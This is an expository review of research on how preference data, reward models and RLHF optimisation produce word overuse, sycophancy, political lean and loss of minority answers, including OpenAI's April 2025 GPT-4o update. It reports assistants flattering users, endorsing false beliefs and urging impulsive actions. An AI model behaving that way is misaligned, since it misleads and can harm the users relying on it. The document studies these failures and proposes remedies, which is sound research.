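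In a later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B and let each model continue the text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. "Underscore", used as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned version had been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training as well as preference training, so this comparison alone cannot show whether preference training caused the increases.

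They therefore asked people to choose between versions of the same abstract. The tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract from the same keywords, and the researchers paired versions of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants, 90 per cent of them in Africa, from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines to resemble the workforce that developers often hire. After excluding careless and hurried responses, they had 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

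Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated many pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4 per cent, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 points. The researchers tested that estimate against zero, so it was bound to be significant. It is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, the figure expected if raters had no preference, and a difference that small could easily happen by chance.

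The experiment also excluded "delve" because the word was already notorious. In the earlier study, 201 participants from India showed no significant overall preference for abstracts with the favoured words, and they tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" near the start. Participants in the later study may have reacted similarly against "nuanced". They chose the wordier style in 54.5 per cent of pairs without "nuanced" but only 46.6 per cent of pairs with it. Testing people who have heard that "delve" is a sign of AI writing therefore can't show how raters reacted to the word before it had that reputation.

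Human feedback remains a plausible source of these words, since a hurried rater might well treat "underscore" as a sign of careful writing. Evidence from other languages fits this account. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study by Juzek of GPT-4.1 in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the model overused a verb meaning "emphasise". If the tuning data are mostly English, we would expect the model to overuse translations of the words it favours in English. But there is still little direct evidence that raters prefer these words.

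### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, meaning that they endorsed users' views against the facts or sound judgement. They then looked for a cause in existing data on which answers people preferred. According to the summary by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The assistants are long out of date, but this finding is about the raters. Users are often right, however, so raters may sometimes have preferred an answer that agreed with the user because it was accurate.

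To test the effect of agreement alone, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 invented questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. One version of each answer agreed excessively with the user. People chose it about half the time, so they showed no clear preference for or against it.

The two findings can both be true. The rewritten answers openly praised the user's insight, and raters may dislike such flattery while still preferring an answer that agrees with the user without praising them. The raters in both studies were also judging other people's conversations. Users who rate their own conversations are the ones being complimented, and may respond differently.

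### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is the update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found the updated model flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

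OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second post, published days later, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

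Because this is the developer's own account of what it changed, it is unusually direct evidence about a commercial assistant. But it does not establish that the thumbs signal was the cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and neither post reports an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

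The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. The company's *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy.

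Sycophancy persists in later assistants. Anthropic reported in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* that an automatic classifier found it in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought such guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The figures depend on how well the classifier recognises sycophancy, and they do not show that human feedback caused it.

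### Who the raters are and what they are told

The raters in these studies have little in common. HelpSteer used contractors in the United States, while Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI-related tasks. Juzek and Ward looked for raters in poorer countries, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users who choose to give them. A model trained on one group's comparisons may learn preferences that another group does not share.

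Research on other kinds of labelling gives reason to expect that raters' backgrounds affect what they reward. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount, annotators' beliefs and identities affect which texts they label as toxic, and the labels in many language datasets agree most closely with the judgements of Western, white, younger and college-educated people. But a plausible explanation that points to a particular group can still be wrong. Juzek and Ward found no support for some commentators' suggestion that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English, in which the word was supposedly common. They compared collections of text from several varieties of English, although most of the collections contained only about a million words.

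The same rater may also judge differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or distressing work could shift what people reward, and write the recorded preference as an average over rater states s:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

Suppose rested raters choose equally often between a familiar and an unfamiliar plan for the high street, while tired raters choose the familiar one 60 per cent of the time. If half the judgements come from tired raters, the familiar plan wins 55 per cent overall. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes that figure more precise but does not bring it closer to 50. This effect of tiredness is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who rank answers.

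Instructions determine what raters look for. Juzek and Ward asked participants which abstract they preferred overall and told them to do their best with hard items. Bharadwaj and colleagues required a detailed justification for each choice, which probably discouraged snap judgements. HelpSteer asked raters to score each attribute separately. These studies also used different people and texts, so comparing them cannot show how much the instructions affected the results.

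According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols don't specify the criteria for judging answers, especially when the raters are experts, so the reward model has to infer them from the raters' choices. Even experts can take shortcuts, such as judging citations without checking the sources. The paper recommends clear rubrics and tools that display the relevant passage. It also found preferences about length and content that differ from those in SciArena, another collection of judgements on scientific answers, and suggests that differences in the raters, the procedures and the answers compared may all contribute.

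### AI judges and written principles

Models used in place of human raters don't get tired, but they show many of the same preferences. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked for typicality. It preferred the more probable answer in 57.5 to 60.2 per cent of pairs, depending on the base model, while people judging summaries did so in 51.6 to 56.4 per cent. The two datasets cover different tasks, so this does not prove that GPT-4 favours familiar text more than people do.

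People and AI judges differ much more in how often they favour agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same pairs as their human raters. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The models' choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

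Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training is what makes language models favor predictable text when they act as judges. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At each stage, the model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, and the analysis held length constant. OLMo-2 slightly preferred predictable stories from the start, and this preference hardly changed with training, although ten story prompts were too few to rule out that it roughly doubled. Zephyr showed no clear preference for predictable stories at any stage. Training made the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared.

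The wording of the question affected these judges even more. Every model reliably preferred a real story to the same words in random order when asked which text was "better", but the trained models no longer did so reliably when asked which was "more creative". One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87 per cent of the time. Larger models may be less affected.

Developers can also give an AI judge written principles, as Anthropic has done. Unlike an unexplained preference between two answers, principles state what the judge should value. But the judge may still favour long or flattering answers. A principle against flattery is of little use if the judge rates answers that praise the user as more helpful. The principles also have little effect unless training gives the resulting scores enough weight.

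Another approach is to train the preference out directly by adding comparisons in which an answer with an unwanted feature loses to a good answer without it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap.

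## What reward models inherit from the models they are built on

When a developer turns a language model into a reward model, only the output layer is new. The other weights start with the language model's values, and training on comparisons then adjusts them. A reward model therefore starts with the associations that the language model learned from its training text.

The comparisons may leave many of those associations in place, because the training loss depends only on the differences in score within the recorded pairs. Suppose raters have compared thousands of recipes, emails and pieces of code, but never an answer about shop rents with one about festivals. The reward model will still score those two answers differently, and the difference will depend partly on what the network learned before it was trained on any comparisons. Two developers who start from different language models can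 therefore use the same comparisons and get reward models that rank answers about high streets differently.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models using exhaustive token search. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. Because the search covers every token rather than a sample, it is certain to find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

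Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". This suggests that the starting model influences the scores, but the developer's training method also preserves that model's ability to generate text, which may preserve more of its leanings than usual.

Of the ten reward models, those built on the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly, but most of this effect disappeared when Christian and colleagues controlled for each model's position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Base model and position are hard to separate in such a small sample, because the three highest-placed models all used Gemma and the next six all used Llama.

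In the search, common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models for questions about the "best" thing and in seven for questions about the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with emotional tone held constant. The pattern then remained in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". The researchers suggest that word frequencies learned in pretraining may affect the reward. Raters' preference for familiar text could have the same effect, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

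### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the contrast between "freedom" and "love" more systematically. They used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for two broad dimensions of human values, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "family".

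The researchers had ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. For each model and prompt, they compared the median ranks of the agency words and the communion words.

When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. If the models had simply given high scores to certain words, they would have done so whatever the question.

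The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The preference is also relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

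A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave less clear results. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for questions about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both kinds of question, so these differences are poor evidence about values.

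### Tracing the difference to the starting models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already be present in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. For positive questions, Llama again ranked the agency words higher and Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and for negative questions the pattern reversed. These results held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so post-training cannot be the only source of the difference.

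They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. For this they used the same relation between reward and optimal policy as DPO:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the model after optimisation, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The formula works for almost any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, r is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

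In practice, the raw log-ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose Gemma gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million. The log-ratio is 9.2, far more than the 1.1 for a word that goes from 10 to 30 per cent. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

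score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. In the example, the ordinary word now scores 0.22 and the symbol almost nothing. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. The measure ranked those ten words highest.

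In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models, with up to 27 billion parameters for Gemma and 70 billion for Llama. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is strong evidence that the two families differ on this question, but it doesn't show which part of their training data or methods caused the difference.

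### Training on identical comparisons

Public reward models differ in their data and training methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each saved version.

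With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. The models moved toward each other as the Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision".

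The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset it. That number is specific to these two small models and this pair of values, and it might change if the experiment were repeated, because training involves some randomness.

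Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B were an exception. They favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based models did, and their gap with the Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork and persisted with the largest amount of Unified Feedback data. The two public models that favoured "LOVE" and "freedom" were another exception, as they still differed strongly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their unusual training method may explain this, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

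According to Christian and colleagues, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models during RLHF. The base model's effect was largest at the start, then shrank but did not disappear.

All these results on agency and communion come from very short answers. The 54 prompts are variations on two questions, and a reward model that prefers "Freedom" as a single word may not prefer a town plan that stresses the freedom of shopkeepers. The earlier paper used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers are still very different from ordinary ones. The researchers did not use their reward models to train a language model, so the effect on an assistant's text is an inference. The experiments cover three model families, all now old, and the models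 in the controlled runs had at most about 3 billion parameters.

### Political lean in reward models

In an earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues found a political lean in reward models but did not locate its source. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They then compared the scores three public reward models gave each side. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was larger in the larger models.

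Human raters were an obvious possible source of the left-leaning bias, since all three models had learned from standard preference data. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models from Pythia, a family of base models, using true and false statements instead of human preferences. The four datasets of statements covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very simple facts about the world. They used three sizes of Pythia, and 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset favoured the left-leaning statements.

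The researchers found political content in about 2 per cent of one training dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean on the dataset of simple facts, but not on the other three.

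These models were not trained on human preferences, so raters' politics cannot explain their lean. Pretraining is a plausible source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to label samples of several training collections. In the Pile, which was used to train Pythia, the classifier found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although only about 6 per cent of the documents had either lean. The stances in the training data also correlated strongly with the language models' stances across eight policy issues (r = 0.88). The correlation covers very few issues and concerns language models rather than reward models.

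The lean also varies by topic, which a general preference for one side would not explain. Both the public models and the ones trained on facts favoured left-leaning statements about renewable energy but right-leaning statements about taxation. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have contributed to this variation by writing more convincing statements for one side on some topics.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which a simple left-wing lean would not predict. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, appear to be the same ones that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left.

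The two results may reflect different measurements. A reward model can prefer the left-leaning statement in most pairs and still spread its probabilities fairly evenly over a survey's options. Its answers would then look more like those of a group whose members disagree than those of a group whose members mostly agree. In Elle's analysis, groups with more extreme political views generally matched the reward models less well, which fits this explanation.

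*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often shifted language models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, whether or not the training text was relevant to politics. If reward models behave similarly, the lean that Fulay and colleagues observed could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything the models learned about truth.

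*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment also contributes to the political lean because its aims, such as avoiding harm, already overlap with left-leaning principles. This could be true of models trained on ordinary preference data, but it is a weaker explanation for models trained only to separate true statements from false ones.

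### How much of the bias comes from pretraining

Swapping instruction data between pretrained models is one way to separate the influence of pretraining from that of later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with two pretrained models and two sets of instruction data. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment when it is described by its survival rate rather than its death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But the grouping was loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The experiment did not involve reward models.

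Supervised fine-tuning can itself have a large effect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on questions about topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came early in training. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Alpaca, barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised the probability of a supportive one by 15 points.

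Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these stances, but their results vary more than that suggests. One preference method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and another by 20. They convincingly attribute the smaller changes to standard preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance. When they built comparisons with a clear difference in stance, preference training did change the models' values.

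Raters often compare a list with a paragraph, so a reward model can learn to prefer lists from those comparisons. Comparisons between independence and community, or between rents and festivals, are probably much rarer. A reward model's preferences on these subjects may therefore come mostly from earlier training, and human feedback may get too much of the blame for them. None of these experiments directly measures how much earlier training contributes.

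Comparing base models can also miss part of what reward models inherit. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from text that mostly describes the problem with failing high streets as a lack of visitors, reward models built on them might all favour that framing. Comparing them would then show no difference on this framing, and a researcher could easily mistake the shared preference for the raters' own. The Pythia experiment avoids this problem because it uses no human preferences, but it covers only political statements.

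The division is even harder to establish for commercial assistants. According to Christian and colleagues, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model as of 2025. If a developer builds its reward model from its own language model, the assistant may inherit the same bias in two ways, through its starting probabilities and through the reward.

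## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a strong default

RLHF maximises the average reward of a model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

If the policy π can be any distribution at all, the best one is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The first factor is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, so an answer with zero probability at the start still has zero probability afterwards. The second factor grows exponentially with reward, so each extra point of reward multiplies it by e^β. Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

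Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the optimum by rewriting the objective as

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first part, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_base(A) / π_base(B)) + β · (r(A) − r(B))

Optimisation therefore adds β times the difference in reward to the starting log-odds.

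### From 55 to 98 per cent

Suppose the starting model uses the visitor framing in half its answers about the high street and the rents framing in the other half. Raters prefer the visitor framing 55 per cent of the time, and nothing else affects their choices. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the visitor framing by e^(0.20β). The table shows the visitor framing's share after optimisation, for starting shares of 50 and 30 per cent.

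| β | Visitor share from 50% | Visitor share from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 88% | 76% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% |

If the model starts out using the two framings equally often and β = 1, it uses the preferred framing 55 per cent of the time, which matches how often raters chose it. At β = 20 the model almost never uses the rents framing, although raters chose it in 45 of every 100 comparisons.

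If the visitor framing starts at 30 per cent, it overtakes the rents framing when β passes about 4.2. This threshold is the log-odds against the visitor framing, log(0.7/0.3), divided by the reward gap. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the threshold for any two answers in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In their account, β determines whether the trained model favours the answer that was already likelier or the one with the higher reward.

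In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual weight on the KL penalty at 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100. They calculate that at β = 10 a preference of 80 per cent becomes a share of 99.9999 per cent, because odds of 4 to 1 raised to the tenth power are about a million to one. Even when raters hardly care which of two synonyms an answer uses, the optimal model can still use one of them nearly every time. If the 52.4 per cent preference that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts full of words ChatGPT overuses were real, it would turn an even split into 72 per cent at β = 10.

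These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a published value of β means little unless we also know how widely the rewards vary.

The loss to users when the rents framing disappears depends on how strongly raters preferred one framing to the other, which the reward gap does not measure. If most raters were close to indifferent, users lose little, but if raters on both sides had firm preferences, 45 per cent of people no longer get the answer they wanted.

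### Which features become more common

Real answers differ in much more than framing, so Shapira and colleagues give a result that covers any feature. Let g be 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for an answer that lacks it. Then

share after − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Z(x) is always positive, so a feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries with e^(βr). If the feature's starting share is p, the covariance is

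p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the feature and m₀ is the average among answers without it.

In the example with an even start, we can set the reward to 0 for the rents framing and 0.20 for the visitor framing. At β = 10, m₁ is 7.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.22. The visitor framing's share rises by 0.25 × 6.44 / 4.22, or 0.38, from 50 to 88 per cent, as in the table.

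The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when the starting share is 1 or 99 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation will hardly shift a model that already strongly favours one answer whatever the user believes. This resistance weakens as optimisation gets stronger. With the same reward gap, a visitor share of 1 per cent rises to only 7 per cent at β = 10, but to 36 per cent at β = 20.

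When β is small, the change in share is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the reward gap. In the example, that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percentage points. When β is larger, the average reward can be misleading, because a few very high scores dominate the average of e^(βr). Suppose every visitor answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of the rents answers score 0 and the other 1 per cent score 3. The visitor answers have a far higher average reward. If both kinds of answer start with equal shares, the visitor share rises to 70 per cent at β = 1 but falls to 20 per cent at β = 3, where the few rents answers that score 3 carry most of the weight.

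The raters' overall choices can mislead in a similar way. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences, the average reward gap between answers with the feature and answers without it equals the average log-odds that the first kind beats the second, which is different from the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose nine in ten visitor answers each beat a rents answer 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth proposes something absurd and wins 1 per cent of the time. Visitor answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the rents answers.

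### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues applied the theory to sycophancy, where the feature is agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions from public test sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

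The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward.

The researchers then optimised more strongly using best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result does show that the reward gap carries over between language models, since the answers used for sorting came from a different one. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than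 the fine-tuned model it started from, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is less certain than the direction of the effect. Different instructions produced the two sets of answers, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement there would not be sycophantic. The reward models are also small compared with those commercial developers probably use.

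Unlike training, best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. Suppose a model gives visitor and rents answers equally often, and every visitor answer scores slightly higher than every rents answer. Picking the best of four would then select a visitor answer 94 per cent of the time. Training with the same gap would need a very large β to reach that rate.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if people rate the answers to their own prompts. A rater who shares a prompt's mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share it. The thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update came from people rating answers to their own prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

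### A penalty on agreement

To prevent this amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the right amount is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. If we applied the same correction to the visitor framing in the example, λ would equal the reward gap of 0.20 and the share would return to 50 per cent. They prove that the corrected policy is the closest one, in KL divergence, to the ordinary optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. It would be too expensive to calculate a separate λ for every prompt, so they suggest one value that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising.

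Shapira and colleagues did not train a language model with this penalty, so they could not measure how well it works or how much it worsens other qualities. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by what it leaves out. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, training against it may push the model toward those forms. The penalty also only holds sycophancy at its starting level, so any from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning would remain. To use a similar penalty on answers about high streets, someone would first have to notice the lean and define the framings.

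### Familiar text when quality is tied

In Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias, the reward is an answer's real usefulness, r_true, plus α · log π_base(y | x). If we put that reward into the closed form, the second term becomes π_base to the power αβ, and the optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ · e^(β · r_true(x, y)), where γ = 1 + αβ

(Zhang and colleagues write 1 + α/β, because their β is the weight on the penalty.) When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their shares depend only on π_base to the power γ.

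If three answers are equally useful but the most familiar starts with a 50 per cent share and the others with 30 and 20 per cent, then γ = 3 changes the shares to 78, 17 and 5 per cent. Any α above zero sharpens the distribution in this way, and as γ grows, the most likely answer's share approaches 100 per cent.

The effect resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but it applies to complete answers rather than single tokens. It favours the most likely individual answer, which may not use the most common framing. Suppose seven different answers with the visitor framing each start with a probability of 10 per cent, and a single stock answer about rents starts at 30 per cent. At γ = 3 the stock answer rises to 79 per cent, even though 70 per cent of the original answers used the visitor framing.

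The measured weight of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, so we cannot put it straight into the formula. If every answer has 200 tokens, we first divide the weight by 200. At β = 10, this gives γ = 1 + 0.57 × 10 / 200, or about 1.03. Without the division, γ would be 6.7.

Even such a small exponent can matter, because long answers differ greatly in probability. If one answer's tokens are typically 10 per cent more probable than another's, the exponent raises the odds of the first answer over the second by a factor of about 1.7. The size of the effect in real training is unknown, partly because the estimates used base models, whereas optimisation normally starts from a fine-tuned model.

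### Whether to blame the objective, the data or the training

Researchers disagree about why minority answers disappear. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame the training objective. In their simplest example, 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model gives that answer every time, even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". A KL penalty does not solve the problem, because it pulls the model toward its starting point rather than toward the raters' preferences. In the table above, a visitor share that starts at 30 per cent reaches only 34 per cent at β = 1, compared with the raters' 55 per cent.

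Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards variety directly. The optimum then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so the visitor framing gets 55 per cent whatever its starting probability. But the KL penalty had also kept the text readable. When they trained the small model OPT-1.3B without it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A revised version treats natural-looking text separately from nonsense. By their own measure, it came 29 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF with one model and 41 per cent closer with another.

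Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which combines two separate effects:

−KL(π ‖ π_base) = H(π) + average of log π_base(y | x)

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, and the other term rewards text that the starting model considers likely. Because the standard objective gives both the same weight, a developer who relaxes the penalty to let the model learn more also weakens the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues weight the two terms separately. With weight h on entropy and c on the other term, the optimum is proportional to π_base^(c/h) · e^(r/h). If h is 1 and c is 0.1, a visitor framing that starts at 30 per cent ends at 53 per cent, close to the raters' 55 per cent.

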